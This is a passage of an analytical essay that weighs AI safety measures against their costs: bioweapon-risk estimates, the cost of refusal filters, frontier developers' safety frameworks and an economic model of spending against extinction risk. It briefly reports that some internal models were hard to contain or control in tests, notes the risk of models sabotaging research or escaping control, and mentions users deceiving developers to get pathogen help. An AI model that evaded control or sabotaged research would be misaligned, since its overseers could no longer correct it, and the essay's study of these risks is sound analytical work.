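Righetti works out the first four separately for biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, science graduates, and everyone else. He then asks what would happen if a trial showed that AI raised the share of science graduates able to make a virus by 10 percentage points, and if AI could also help plan an attack. In that scenario, the yearly chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15 percent to about 1 percent, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000. He uses a VSL of $8.75 million, which puts the 12,000 extra deaths at about $100 billion a year.

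Nearly half of the added risk comes from Righetti's assumption that easier methods would double the share of people without biology doctorates who try. Under the published inputs, risk would rise by about 0.5 percentage points instead of 1 if AI made people more capable but no more willing. There is very little evidence about willingness. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) mentions five cases, disclosed by Anthropic, of users who hid their country while asking Claude for help enhancing pathogens or toxins. These cases show that some people ask, but not how many would attempt an attack.

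Righetti's figure of 12,000 is probably too low for a cost-benefit analysis, even if every input is right. He assumes 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, so a rise of 0.9 percentage points would add 22,500 deaths. His totals are lower, apparently because they are medians from simulations, whereas expected harm is a mean. The difference is large because his 90 percent range for the AI scenario runs from 1,200 to 305,000 deaths a year. If the uncertainty follows a lognormal curve, which has a long upper tail, the mean is about four times the median and AI would add about 50,000 expected deaths a year.

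Six experts and five forecasters reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. Their medians rose from 2,000 deaths a year to 8,000, an increase half as large as Righetti's. The medians for the six experts alone rose only from 5,000 to 7,000.

Righetti also describes a scenario in which AI helps find new viruses that could cause an epidemic, with 52,000 expected deaths a year. Guerra (2026) writes in *Newly created viruses are a warning* that scientists have now used AI to produce novel viruses. That makes the scenario more plausible, though producing a new virus is much easier than finding one that would spread among people.

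### The laboratory trial

Active Site, a non-profit, has since run a trial of the kind Righetti's method calls for, but on simpler tasks. It gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three core laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports that 6.6 percent of those with only internet access finished all three, compared with 5.2 percent of those who could also use LLMs, some with their biological safeguards removed. These percentages represent about five and four people, so the trial can't rule out that AI doubled the success rate, but it is strong evidence against the median forecaster's prediction that 27 percent of the AI group would succeed.

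After forecasters saw the results, their median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. They would raise it to 0.7 percent if a later trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed.

These answers cast doubt on the earlier estimate of 1.5 percent. AI had already matched the virologists before the second survey, yet participants in that survey put the risk at 0.3 percent even before they knew the trial's results. They were mostly different people from the first panel, answering a slightly different question, and they may have assumed that safeguards would be in place. Still, AI's ability to answer virology questions seems to help beginners in the lab less than the first panel assumed. The trial used models from mid-2025, and those available at the end of 2026 are far more capable.

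The Forecasting Research Institute now also publishes forecasts by AI models, which it introduced in *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). These cover harm from human-caused epidemics and can be updated whenever a new model or trial appears.

### Working the sum

A quick reading of the 2025 study would subtract its lowest forecast with safeguards, 0.4 percent, from its highest without them, 1.5 percent. A cut of 1.1 percentage points in the yearly risk of an event that kills 100,000 people prevents 1,100 expected deaths, worth $11 billion at a VSL of $10 million. But the two forecasts belong to different scenarios. In the scenario where experts did consider safeguards, the risk fell from 1.25 to 0.4 percent, so the correct sum is

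Benefit per year = 0.0085 × 100,000 × $10 million = $8.5 billion

Several things could make this estimate wrong by a factor of ten. The cut in risk might be much smaller, as the laboratory trial suggests. The death toll is probably higher, because 100,000 is the minimum for an event to count and Righetti's average is 25 times that. One developer's filter also accounts for only part of the cut, since the experts were judging a package that included DNA screening and safeguards at every leading company. And only the risk added by a release counts, so the filter prevents nothing if a refused user can get the same help from an open-weight model.

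To compare these benefits with a cost, suppose that a developer spends $10 billion a year on computing to answer 500 million queries a day, and that each refusal costs the user $1. All three numbers are invented. The newer filter then costs $191 million a year, with $100 million in computing and $91 million in refusals. The first version, which adds 23.7 percent to computing costs and refuses 0.38 percent of queries, costs about $3.1 billion a year.

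| Assumptions | Expected deaths prevented per year | Benefit | Newer filter | First version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85-point cut, 100,000 deaths, all credit to one developer | 850 | $8.5 billion | Passes | Passes |
| Cut ten times smaller | 85 | $850 million | Passes | Fails |
| Developer's share one-tenth | 85 | $850 million | Passes | Fails |
| Death toll ten times higher | 8,500 | $85 billion | Passes | Passes |
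| Smaller cut and one-tenth share | 8.5 | $85 million | Fails | Fails |
| Smaller cut, one-tenth share, higher death toll | 85 | $850 million | Passes | Fails |
| Smaller cut, one-tenth share, death toll ten times lower | 0.85 | $8.5 million | Fails | Fails |

The newer filter passes if it prevents about 19 expected deaths a year, equivalent to lowering the yearly chance of a 100,000-death epidemic by roughly 1 in 5,000. It fails when the risk reduction and the developer's share are both small, unless epidemics kill many more than the minimum. With Righetti's 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, even that combination is worth about $2.1 billion. The last row requires a death toll too low to count in the experts' forecast. So the case for the newer filter is strong, provided the filter makes some real difference to what an attacker can do. The first version passes only if one developer's filter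 achieves much of what the whole package is expected to achieve, or if epidemics are far deadlier than the minimum.

The choice of VSL matters less here than it did for the home-repair assistant. In their survey, Parry and colleagues counted an outbreak as major if it caused 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage, which implies $10 million per death. In its newer AI forecasts, the institute treats 100,000 deaths as equivalent to $220 billion, or $2.2 million each. Using the lower value would reduce the benefit by a factor of about 4.5, whereas the other inputs together can change it by a factor of thousands. Very large death tolls are also a problem because they can dominate the expected value even when they are extremely unlikely.

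### Restricting legitimate biologists

These numbers make a ban on a whole field much harder to justify than a filter. Suppose a developer bars all virology questions and 100,000 scientists each lose $10,000 worth of work a year as a result. The ban costs $1 billion a year, so to be justified it must prevent 100 expected deaths a year beyond those the filter already prevents. If each scientist loses only $1,000, ten deaths are enough. If each loses $100,000, the ban must prevent 1,000 deaths, more than the entire package of safeguards prevents in the first row of the table.

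Nobody has measured what scientists lose under a ban, or how much more protection it provides than a narrower filter. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, says some developers have only begun to explore methods for turning safeguard tests into estimates of residual risk. A ban could make an attack less likely but also increase the death toll of an epidemic, whether natural or deliberate, by slowing virologists' work on vaccines and tests.

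A developer can avoid some of this uncertainty by checking who is asking. The Frontier Model Forum lists user verification and different levels of access among the safeguards its members use. If a university can vouch for a virologist, the developer can answer the virologist's questions and keep the restriction for unverified users. Verification burdens students, small laboratories and scientists in poorer countries most, and the users who hid their location from Anthropic show that some people will try to deceive the developer. Even so, verification probably preserves more research for each unit of risk than a ban does.

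### When safeguards become cheaper

The cost of the filter in the example fell sixteenfold between the first version and the newer one. If the benefit is $850 million, the first version cost 3.6 times as much as it was worth. A developer could have declined it under marginal balancing, the Hand formula or ALARP with a disproportion factor of 3, but not under ALARP with a factor of 10. The newer version costs less than a quarter of its benefit, so a developer could not justify leaving it out under any of these rules. Regulators and courts can therefore reasonably require more as engineers make a safeguard cheaper, even if the danger stays the same. A legal standard that named a particular design would soon be out of date. Comparing cost with risk would instead make the standard stricter automatically as costs fell.

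The 1 percent figure covers only running the filter. A new developer would also have to build and test it; Anthropic's testers spent more than 1,700 hours on the newer version alone. A company that publishes its model for download can't rely on this kind of filter, because anyone who runs a copy can leave it out. Such companies would need to make the model itself less dangerous, for example by removing hazardous material from its training data. The Frontier Model Forum warns that removing all material with possible harmful uses would make models much less useful to scientists.

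Cheaper computing also changes which cost is worth reducing next. In the example, refusals now make up nearly half of the newer filter's cost. The design with two classifiers in sequence refused 0.036 percent of queries, compared with 0.050 percent for the newer filter, but needed eight times as much computing. On the example's numbers, switching to it would cost about $576 million a year and avoid 26 million refusals, or about $23 per refusal avoided. That is too much for a casual question that the user can take elsewhere, but it could be well worth paying for a biologist who would otherwise lose a day's work.

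## How frontier developers decide that a model is safe enough

A company can apply marginal balancing to a filter because it can measure what the filter costs and what it blocks. Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, must also decide whether to train or release a model at all, given the risk that remains after every safeguard. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. Many leading developers now publish a safety framework, a policy on how they assess and respond to catastrophic risks.

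### Capability triggers

Most frameworks rely on capability triggers. If tests show that a model can do a certain dangerous thing, the company must have specified safeguards in place before it goes further. *responsible scaling policy v3*, a post by someone who developed the idea in 2023 with the independent evaluator METR, says one original goal was to push companies to work urgently on safeguards, since they would need them before they could have a more capable model.

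| Developer and version | What sets the rule off | What the developer then does |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | A model can "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons | Keeps filters at least as robust as its first constitutional classifiers, with access controls and security |
| OpenAI, 2025 | A model reaches a "High" or "Critical" capability level | Adds safeguards at High; will "halt further development" at Critical |
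| Google DeepMind, 2025 | A model reaches a Critical Capability Level, which brings "heightened risk of severe harm" | Raises security and considers limits on deployment |
| Meta, 2025 | A model would "uniquely enable" a listed catastrophe, such as the automated takeover of a well-protected company network | Reduces the risk to "moderate levels", or stops development |

The Anthropic row comes from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which was still current at the start of December. The other rows describe the versions that Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Companies revise these documents often. For example, Anthropic issued five versions between February and July 2026.

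None of these triggers lets a company skip a safeguard because it is expensive. Cost matters earlier, when the company decides how high to set the trigger and how much protection to require above it. A developer that sets the trigger higher avoids paying for the safeguards on every model that falls just below it. One way to meet Anthropic's trigger for automated AI research is for models to replace all the company's researchers at no more than five times a competitive price. That price limit is a measure of how capable the models are, not of what it costs to make them safe.

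### From acceptable levels to justified risks

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would "keep risks below acceptable levels". Taken literally, this was a risk threshold without a number, and no benefit could justify exceeding it. Since February 2026, the company's regular risk reports have instead had to explain whether "the identified risks are justified by corresponding benefits".

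Anthropic attributes the change to competition. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace of development and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic therefore separates the safeguards it expects to adopt whatever others do from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone.

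The new rule lets a company count a model's benefits, including the benefits lost by delaying or withholding it. It differs from marginal balancing because it compares the model's total benefit with its total risk. Suppose that the home-repair assistant in the first example brings its users $100 million of benefit a year. Without safeguards it causes 1.5 expected deaths, worth $15 million. Its benefits easily justify its risks, so it would pass even without a $1 million filter that would prevent $6 million of harm. A total comparison can show that a product is better than nothing, but a company also has to decide whether the next safeguard is worth its cost. Anthropic deals with that question separately, through its list of planned safeguards and a published roadmap of goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments".

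The policy also does not specify how much benefit would justify a given level of risk. The company's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is responsible for implementing the policy, make the final judgement. The section headings of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) describe particular risks as "low", "very unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Expected deaths cannot be calculated from these phrases, so an outsider who accepted every finding still could not work out how large the benefits had to be.

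Google's 2018 AI principles contained a stricter version of the same test. The company would proceed with a risky application only where the benefits "substantially outweigh the risks". Like a disproportion factor, the word "substantially" requires a margin in favour of safety, but Google did not say how large that margin should be.

*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research centre GovAI, considers it better on balance for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain promises it won't follow. GovAI also worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

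### What the frameworks leave out

Stelling and colleagues scored 12 frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, which they derived from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Anthropic came first with 34 percent, followed by OpenAI with 33, Meta with 21 and Google DeepMind with 20. Cohere came last with 8 percent, and the median was 18. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would score 54 percent, so most companies could improve considerably by adopting what their peers already do.

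None of the 12 states how much risk it will accept as a probability combined with a severity, which is the most important gap for anyone trying to put a price on risk. Some give the severity alone. xAI's limit for misuse refers to more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, and OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. If the human and economic thresholds in each definition are meant to be equivalent, xAI values a death at about $10 million, close to the official American figure, and OpenAI values a death or grave injury at something like $100 million. But severity alone can't settle a decision, because a 1 in 10 chance of 100 deaths is worth stopping a release for and a 1 in 10 million chance of the same harm is not.

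The frameworks also have no measurable standard for safeguards against misuse, such as a rule that fewer than 1 percent of attempts to get around them may succeed. Companies could write one, since Anthropic has already measured how often such attempts fail. It reported that Claude refused over 95 percent of them with its first filter.

The ranking deserves less weight than these gaps. It covers Anthropic's older policy, and the researchers' organisation, SaferAI, helped the Emirati company G42 write the framework that came third. Another scorecard, AI Lab Watch, assesses more than the frameworks, and it gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent. A company may also act differently from what it promised in writing. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without the report on test results that its framework had led people to expect.

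Legal penalties could make developers' safety promises vaguer. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework. A developer that promises a 99 percent refusal rate and achieves 98 percent has violated its framework, but it is harder to show that a developer failed to provide "appropriate" safeguards. The fine is also small compared with the revenue a company might lose by delaying a major model.

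### Limits stated as probabilities

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) examine an alternative to capability triggers in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. A risk threshold limits the harm itself rather than a capability that could cause it. American aviation rules, for example, limit the chance of a failure that would prevent a safe landing to one in a billion per hour of flight. With thresholds like this, a company could compare biological and cyber risks in the same units. It would also have to choose its limit before it had a finished model and a strong motive to find the risk acceptable.

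Risk thresholds are difficult to apply because someone has to estimate the risk. Developers have few past accidents to learn from, and a company facing a strict limit has a strong incentive to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies use risk thresholds mainly to set their capability triggers, and that for now the thresholds inform decisions but not determine them.

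To use invented numbers, suppose a regulator decides that one developer's model may add no more than 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a major man-made epidemic. Analysts expect 50 people a year to attempt an attack with the model's help. The model may then raise the chance of success by at most 1 in 500,000 per attempt, and the developer sets its trigger at the test score that corresponds to this increase. If a filter denies help to 19 of every 20 attackers, the limit for each attempt the model still helps is 20 times higher, at 1 in 25,000. But if 500 people would try instead of 50, both per-attempt limits are ten times too high.

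Koessler and colleagues describe two ways to account for safeguard costs. A regulator can set a looser risk limit where safety is expensive, or combine a fixed upper limit with ALARP below it, as HSE does. Benefits should count when the regulator chooses the limit, even if nobody may appeal to them afterwards. Shipping regulators used aviation, which has good data and an excellent safety record, to estimate how much benefit should accompany each expected death, and they measured benefit by company revenue. For AI, that measure would miss a great deal, since revenue does not reflect the full value of a scientific discovery.

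Raman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, are less inclined to wait for better data. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), they call for thresholds that are "good, not perfect", and suggest some for eight kinds of risk, from weapons and cyberattacks to discrimination and economic disruption. They aim to prevent intolerable outcomes instead of reducing the harm afterwards. A rough limit is better than none if it errs on the strict side, but a lax one could do harm because a company can point to it as permission.

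The European Union has made some of this a formal duty. A developer can sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) to show that it meets the AI Act's requirements for the most powerful models, though Meta refused to sign in 2025. Signatories must decide in advance how they will judge whether a systemic risk, meaning one with large-scale effects on society, is acceptable. They must define measurable risk tiers based at least on capabilities, leave a safety margin for error, and go ahead only if they find the risks acceptable. The Code gives no acceptable probability and no disproportion factor, so a company can consider cost in its own reading of "acceptable", much as it can under Article 9, but it must justify that reading to the EU's AI Office.

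### How much testing is enough

Tests also take time and money, and the AI Act calls for measures in proportion to the severity and probability of the risk. To save effort, Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators first use the computing power spent on training, which is easy to measure, to pick out the models that need a closer look. The EU presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers would then test the selected models for dangerous capabilities and attempt a full risk estimate only where it could affect the decision.

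The value of information limits how much a developer should spend on evaluation, as it limited verification in the weld example. Suppose a thorough evaluation costs $5 million, including the delay. If it finds a dangerous capability, the developer will add safeguards that cost $200 million and avoid $1 billion of expected harm, a net gain of $800 million. The evaluation is worth buying if the chance of such a finding is above about 0.6 percent. The chance would easily exceed that threshold for a new frontier model, but might not for a small update to a model the company has already examined. The EU Code reflects similar reasoning in allowing lighter evaluation of models that are at least as safe as one already assessed. The difficulty is that a developer has to judge how much a model has changed before running the tests that would show it.

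### Confidence and its alternatives

In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (2025), Joe Collman, Joe Rogero and Brewer reject the approach more broadly, arguing that the frameworks assume more confidence than anyone can justify. To rely on a capability trigger, a company has to believe that it has listed the right dangers, that its tests will reveal them in time, and that its planned safeguards will work on a system more capable than any it has built.

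Anthropic's threshold for automated research supports the second part of this objection. The threshold counts as met if, among other things, the company observes or expects AI to progress at twice its earlier pace, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed with the company that its models of mid-July posed a low catastrophic risk, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic declared on 10 November that it had met its threshold, because of what it expected from future models. Anthropic's report on its newest model, dated 9 November, had concluded that the model itself did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements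 are compatible, but they show how much judgement is involved in deciding whether a model has met a threshold.

The usual reply is that the alternatives need estimates too. A risk threshold requires everything a capability trigger requires, plus estimates of how likely people are to misuse the model and how much damage would result. Even a decision to stop all development depends on a judgment that the danger of continuing outweighs what people would lose by stopping.

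That reply is effective against anyone who would simply replace triggers with risk thresholds, but less so against Collman, Rogero and Brewer, because a rule can still specify what to do when the risk is uncertain. Under ALARP the duty-holder has to prove its case, so uncertainty counts against going ahead without the safeguard. If a framework instead lets a company proceed unless its tests find a problem, the company can go ahead despite the uncertainty. Developers could shift the burden of proof without better risk estimates by requiring a positive argument that the model is safe. Anthropic recommends such arguments for the industry, although they can also contain mistakes.

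### ALARP and a near-infinite harm

A structured argument of this kind is called a safety case, and British industries have used them for decades. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) consider how to write one for frontier AI, and criticise earlier attempts for concentrating on release. They point out that an aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and that crash-free test flights are only part of the evidence. Timing also affects cost. Leaving hazardous biology out of the training data is fairly cheap before training begins, but may require retraining the model if the developer thinks of it at the end. A company that waits until release to consider ALARP will find that many good measures have become disproportionately expensive.

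Feakins and colleagues also raise a problem with multiplying probability by severity, as risk assessors do, when the harm is extreme. Human extinction seems close to infinitely severe, so even a negligible chance of it would rule out any deployment. They suggest that ALARP eases this problem because it lets a developer go ahead once the cost of reducing the risk further is grossly disproportionate to the improvement.

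ALARP can't limit spending if the severity really is infinite. Any reduction in the probability of an infinite loss has infinite value, so no finite cost could be disproportionate to it. The analyst must first give extinction a finite value. Counting only the 8.2 billion people now alive, at HSE's £2,264,000 each, a cut of one in a million in the probability of extinction is worth about £19 billion. Marginal balancing would then require a developer to spend up to that amount, and ALARP with a disproportion factor of 10 would require up to £190 billion.

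HSE's limits around ALARP create a second obstacle. Suppose that advanced AI has a 1 percent chance of causing human extinction over ten years. That is a risk of about 1 in 1,000 a year for every person alive, ten times HSE's limit of 1 in 10,000 for members of the public. Duty-holders can't argue about cost above that limit, so developers would have to reduce the chance of extinction over the decade to about 0.1 percent before they could argue that the cost of the next safeguard was grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove.

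Even the lower figure looks far too lenient. HSE's individual limits are meant for hazards that threaten the few people near a factory or power station. If everyone faced a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, the expected toll would be 820,000 deaths a year. HSE's separate criterion for large accidents allows 50 deaths at a major site no more than once in 5,000 years. If the permitted frequency falls in proportion to the number of deaths, the limit for killing everyone is roughly 1 in 800 billion a year. HSE has never proposed extending its criterion this far, and no safety case could demonstrate a risk that low. National limits already vary widely for much smaller accidents. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues cite a British limit for transporting dangerous substances that is 100,000 times looser than a Swiss one for tunnels and fixed installations.

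ALARP would still improve on current frameworks in one respect. Feakins and colleagues let the "risk owner" decide whether to accept a risk, and for a frontier model that would usually be the developer. In Britain, HSE or a court can overrule that decision, and can compare it with recognised good practice. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that frontier AI has few settled standards of this kind. Without them, a developer that applied ALARP to itself would also be the judge of whether it had reduced the risk enough.

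### Counting only the added risk

HSE's limit could apply to each developer's risk or to their combined risk. If ten developers contribute equally to that 1 percent chance of extinction, each imposes a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year. Each is then exactly at the limit and can argue about the cost of reducing its risk further, even though the combined risk is ten times the limit.

Several frameworks allow this kind of division. Stelling and colleagues found clauses in OpenAI's framework and Anthropic's older one that let each company judge its safeguards partly by what competitors do. Anthropic reasoned that if a rival had already released an equally dangerous model without equal protection, "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". Meta's phrase "uniquely enable" has a similar effect, because a model can't uniquely enable something that another model already makes possible.

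Added risk is the right measure of what one release changes, as it was for the biological filters. But two problems arise when every developer reasons this way.

Small risks can accumulate when each new model is judged against the models already in use. Suppose each company may release any model that adds no more than 1 in 100,000 to the yearly chance of catastrophe, compared with that baseline. Five companies that each release four models a year at this limit add 1 in 5,000 to the risk in the first year. If the old models stay in use and the risks add up, the added risk reaches 1 in 1,000 a year after five years. Every release still complies with the rule, because the baseline includes the risk from earlier releases.

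In the second case, the developers' models are substitutes for one another. Suppose an attacker needs only one unfiltered model, and that having at least one available adds 0.5 percentage points to the yearly chance of an epidemic that kills 100,000 people. At a VSL of $10 million, the expected harm is $5 billion a year. Five developers could remove this harm if each spent $100 million on filters.

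| Number of the other four developers with filters | Harm avoided if the fifth adds one | Cost to the fifth |
|---|---|---|
| None to three | $0 | $100 million |
| All four | $5 billion | $100 million |

Together the filters cost a tenth of the harm they avoid. But as long as one other company leaves its filter out, neither marginal balancing nor ALARP gives a developer reason to install one. Once the other four have filters, the fifth becomes responsible for the entire risk and should clearly install one, if it counts harm to the public. It is therefore stable for all five companies to have filters or for none to, and which outcome the industry reaches depends on what each company expects from the others.

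Koessler and colleagues warn that if developers count the models they expect from competitors as part of the baseline, each may behave recklessly partly because it assumes the others will. They also note that the right baseline is unclear even in principle, since it could include no AI, all existing AI, or only other companies' AI. A regulator could avoid the problem by limiting the total risk and dividing that limit among developers. American space regulators once had separate limits of 30 in a million for each of three dangers from a rocket launch, and replaced them with a single combined limit of about 100 in a million. The same arithmetic applies to AI developers, so the more of them there are, the stricter each one's limit has to be.

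Anthropic's current policy puts some conditions on the argument that a model adds little risk. If the company considers the industry's total risk high and relies partly on its own share being small, it must describe what competitors are doing and what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the report. The company must also acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk. These rules make the company's reasoning visible but don't limit the industry's total risk.

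Conditional promises could do more, because they change what companies expect of each other. Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment as needed if it has or will soon have a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It would then have to make a strong argument that it had contained the catastrophic risk. But the promise lapses once the company no longer believes it has a significant lead, and in a close race it may never apply. In the five-filter example, a more useful promise would be for each company to install a filter if the other four do, provided each could check that the others had kept their word.

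### Models that staff would not release

The companies now face competitive pressure to release models despite internal doubts about safety. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, an Axios story of 24 November based on more than two dozen sources, that many employees no longer believe their companies can safely release their strongest internal models. Some of these models had been hard to contain or control in tests. Some insiders think the companies can fix the problem, while others want them to stop training. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases.

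Staff are also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Restricting a model to internal use greatly reduces the chance that a member of the public will use it to build a weapon. It does much less to stop a model from sabotaging the company's own research or escaping its control, and the public loses most of the benefits. For those dangers, a company that counts benefits could find an internal model harder to justify than a released one. A framework that applies only at release would not cover this decision, so Anthropic's policy also requires it to report on internal models whose risks go significantly beyond those it has already analysed.

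Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its safeguards, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay on 30 November. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) described a pause in the general release of new advanced models, which is a different and potentially longer commitment.

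Such a delay has a cost even if nobody calculates it. If six weeks cost society a hypothetical $3 billion in lost benefits, then at a VSL of $10 million the delay is worthwhile if it prevents 300 expected deaths, which is equivalent to lowering the chance of human extinction by about 1 in 27 million. Even a very small reduction in risk would therefore justify the delay, provided the company spends the time on safeguards that work and a less careful rival does not fill the gap. The cost to Anthropic itself may have been smaller still. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company's shares rose on the news, though a share price does not include what customers lose while they wait.

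## How much an economy should spend against an AI catastrophe

The calculation that could justify a six-week delay at one company can also be done for a whole country. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones does it for the United States. He asks what share of national income Americans should give up to lower the chance that AI kills everyone, counting only people who are already alive. He assumes that companies will develop advanced AI. In 2024 he addressed the separate question of whether AI's benefits could justify an extinction risk at all, which Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner have also modelled.

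Jones uses Covid-19 as his benchmark. The disease had a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent, and Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP to limit the deaths, largely by working and going out less. Many experts think AI poses at least as large a risk. Jones builds a model to work out the right amount to spend on AI risk, because he does not claim that 4 percent was the right amount for Covid.

### Consumption or protection

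In the model, a typical person has an income *y*, spends *x* of it on reducing the risk of extinction and consumes the rest, *c*. The risk, *δ(x)*, falls as spending rises. Extinction can strike only once, at the end of a period of about ten years. The person chooses *x* to maximise

u(y − x) + (1 − δ(x)) × βV

Here *u* is the utility, or satisfaction, from consumption during the period, *V* is the utility of the rest of the person's life, and *β* reduces *V* slightly because it comes later. One more dollar of protection costs the satisfaction that the dollar would have bought, *u′(c)*. In return, it lowers the risk of losing everything in *V*. At the best level of spending the two are equal:

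u′(c) = −δ′(x) × βV

This is marginal balancing applied to a whole economy. In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, rewrites the condition in terms of the value of a statistical life (VSL) as −δ′(x) = 1/VSL. With a VSL of $10 million, people should keep paying until one more dollar from each of them would lower the risk by only 1 in 10 million.

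To turn the condition into a share of income, multiply both sides by *x* and divide by *c × u′(c)*. If *s* is the share spent on protection,

s ÷ (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when everyone spends 1 percent more. Jones assumes it is at least 0.01, so that 1 percent more spending removes at least one ten-thousandth of the risk. He sets the risk at 1 percent. The value of life is in years of consumption, and $10 million divided by average American consumption of $56,000 is about 180. The result is

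0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

### The published results

That estimate treats effectiveness as fixed, although each extra dollar should achieve less than the one before. In his full model, Jones assumes that spending can remove only part of the risk and that this part shrinks exponentially as spending rises. He also ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn at random from wide ranges.

| Input | Baseline | Range in the simulations |
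|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk with no spending | 1% | 0–2% |
| Share of the risk that money can remove | 50% | 0–100% |
| Part of the removable risk that one full year's GDP would eliminate | 50% | 0–99% |
| Value of a life | $10 million | $5–15 million |
| Years until the risk arrives | 10 | 5–20 |
| Weight on future generations | None | None |

With the baseline inputs, the best choice is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. With half the initial risk, the best share is 8.3 percent. The best share averages 8.1 percent across the simulations and is at least 1 percent in about two-thirds of them.

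In 33.1 percent of runs the best amount is zero. This happens when even the first dollar costs more than the protection it buys, which in the model is roughly when

effectiveness × years × willingness to pay < 1

Effectiveness is now the share of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate. Willingness to pay is the value, in years of GDP, of eliminating all of that risk. The baseline gives 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, well above 1. The product would fall to 0.6 if spending were a fifth as effective, and to 0.3 if the risk were 0.1 percent. Both are below 1, so in either case people should spend nothing.

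The National Bureau of Economic Research has since published the paper as a book chapter. Its abstract repeats every figure in the abstract of Jones's working paper, and the only substantive change is that the risk now arises over the next "decade or two" instead of the next decade. An article from Stanford's business school by Gilson (2026) also gives an average slightly above 8 percent, with zero spending in about a third of the simulations. It puts 1 percent of GDP at more than $310 billion a year.

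### Adding up ten years of spending

The figure of 15.8 percent of GDP is inconsistent with its inputs. GDP per person is about $85,000, so the baseline programme costs each American about $13,400 a year, or $134,000 over ten years. It lowers each person's risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth $33,000 at $10 million a life. Even removing the entire 1 percent risk would be worth only $100,000. Balancing marginal costs and benefits can't lead to a programme that costs four times what it is worth.

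The discrepancy appears to come from mixed units. Jones sets income equal to 1, which stands for ten years of GDP when he works out how effective spending is but one year of consumption when he values a life. A life worth 180 years of consumption is worth only 18 ten-year periods of it, so the model overstates the benefit of protection tenfold. The number of years should cancel out of the condition for spending nothing. The baseline then gives 0.3 instead of 3, and a more exact calculation gives 0.42, so the first dollar buys about 42 cents' worth of protection.

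Solving the published equation reproduces the published results to the decimal. The last column of the table shows the results when both quantities are put in the same units.

| Assumptions | Published optimum, share of GDP a year | With matching units |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0 |
| Half the baseline risk (0.5%) | 8.3% | 0 |
| Twice the baseline risk (2%) | 23.2% | 0 |
| A year's GDP eliminates 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0 |
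| Life worth $15 million | 20.2% | 0 |
| A future generation as large as the present one also counts | 29.5% | 4.9% |

By a rough estimate, 85 percent of the simulations would also come out at zero, instead of 33.1 percent. The shorter calculation has the same problem. Its 1.8 percent is a share of one year's consumption, or about $1,000 a person in total. Spread over ten years, it comes to 0.18 percent a year.

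The correction weakens the claim that a 1 percent risk justifies such spending, but not the case for spending among people who think the risk is higher. Over a ten-year period, dividing the benefit by ten has the same effect as dividing the risk by ten, so the right amount to spend is 15.8 percent for a 10 percent risk and 8.3 percent for a 5 percent risk. The break-even point is a risk of about 2.4 percent. In the largest survey of AI researchers, which Jones cites, the median estimate was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question's wording.

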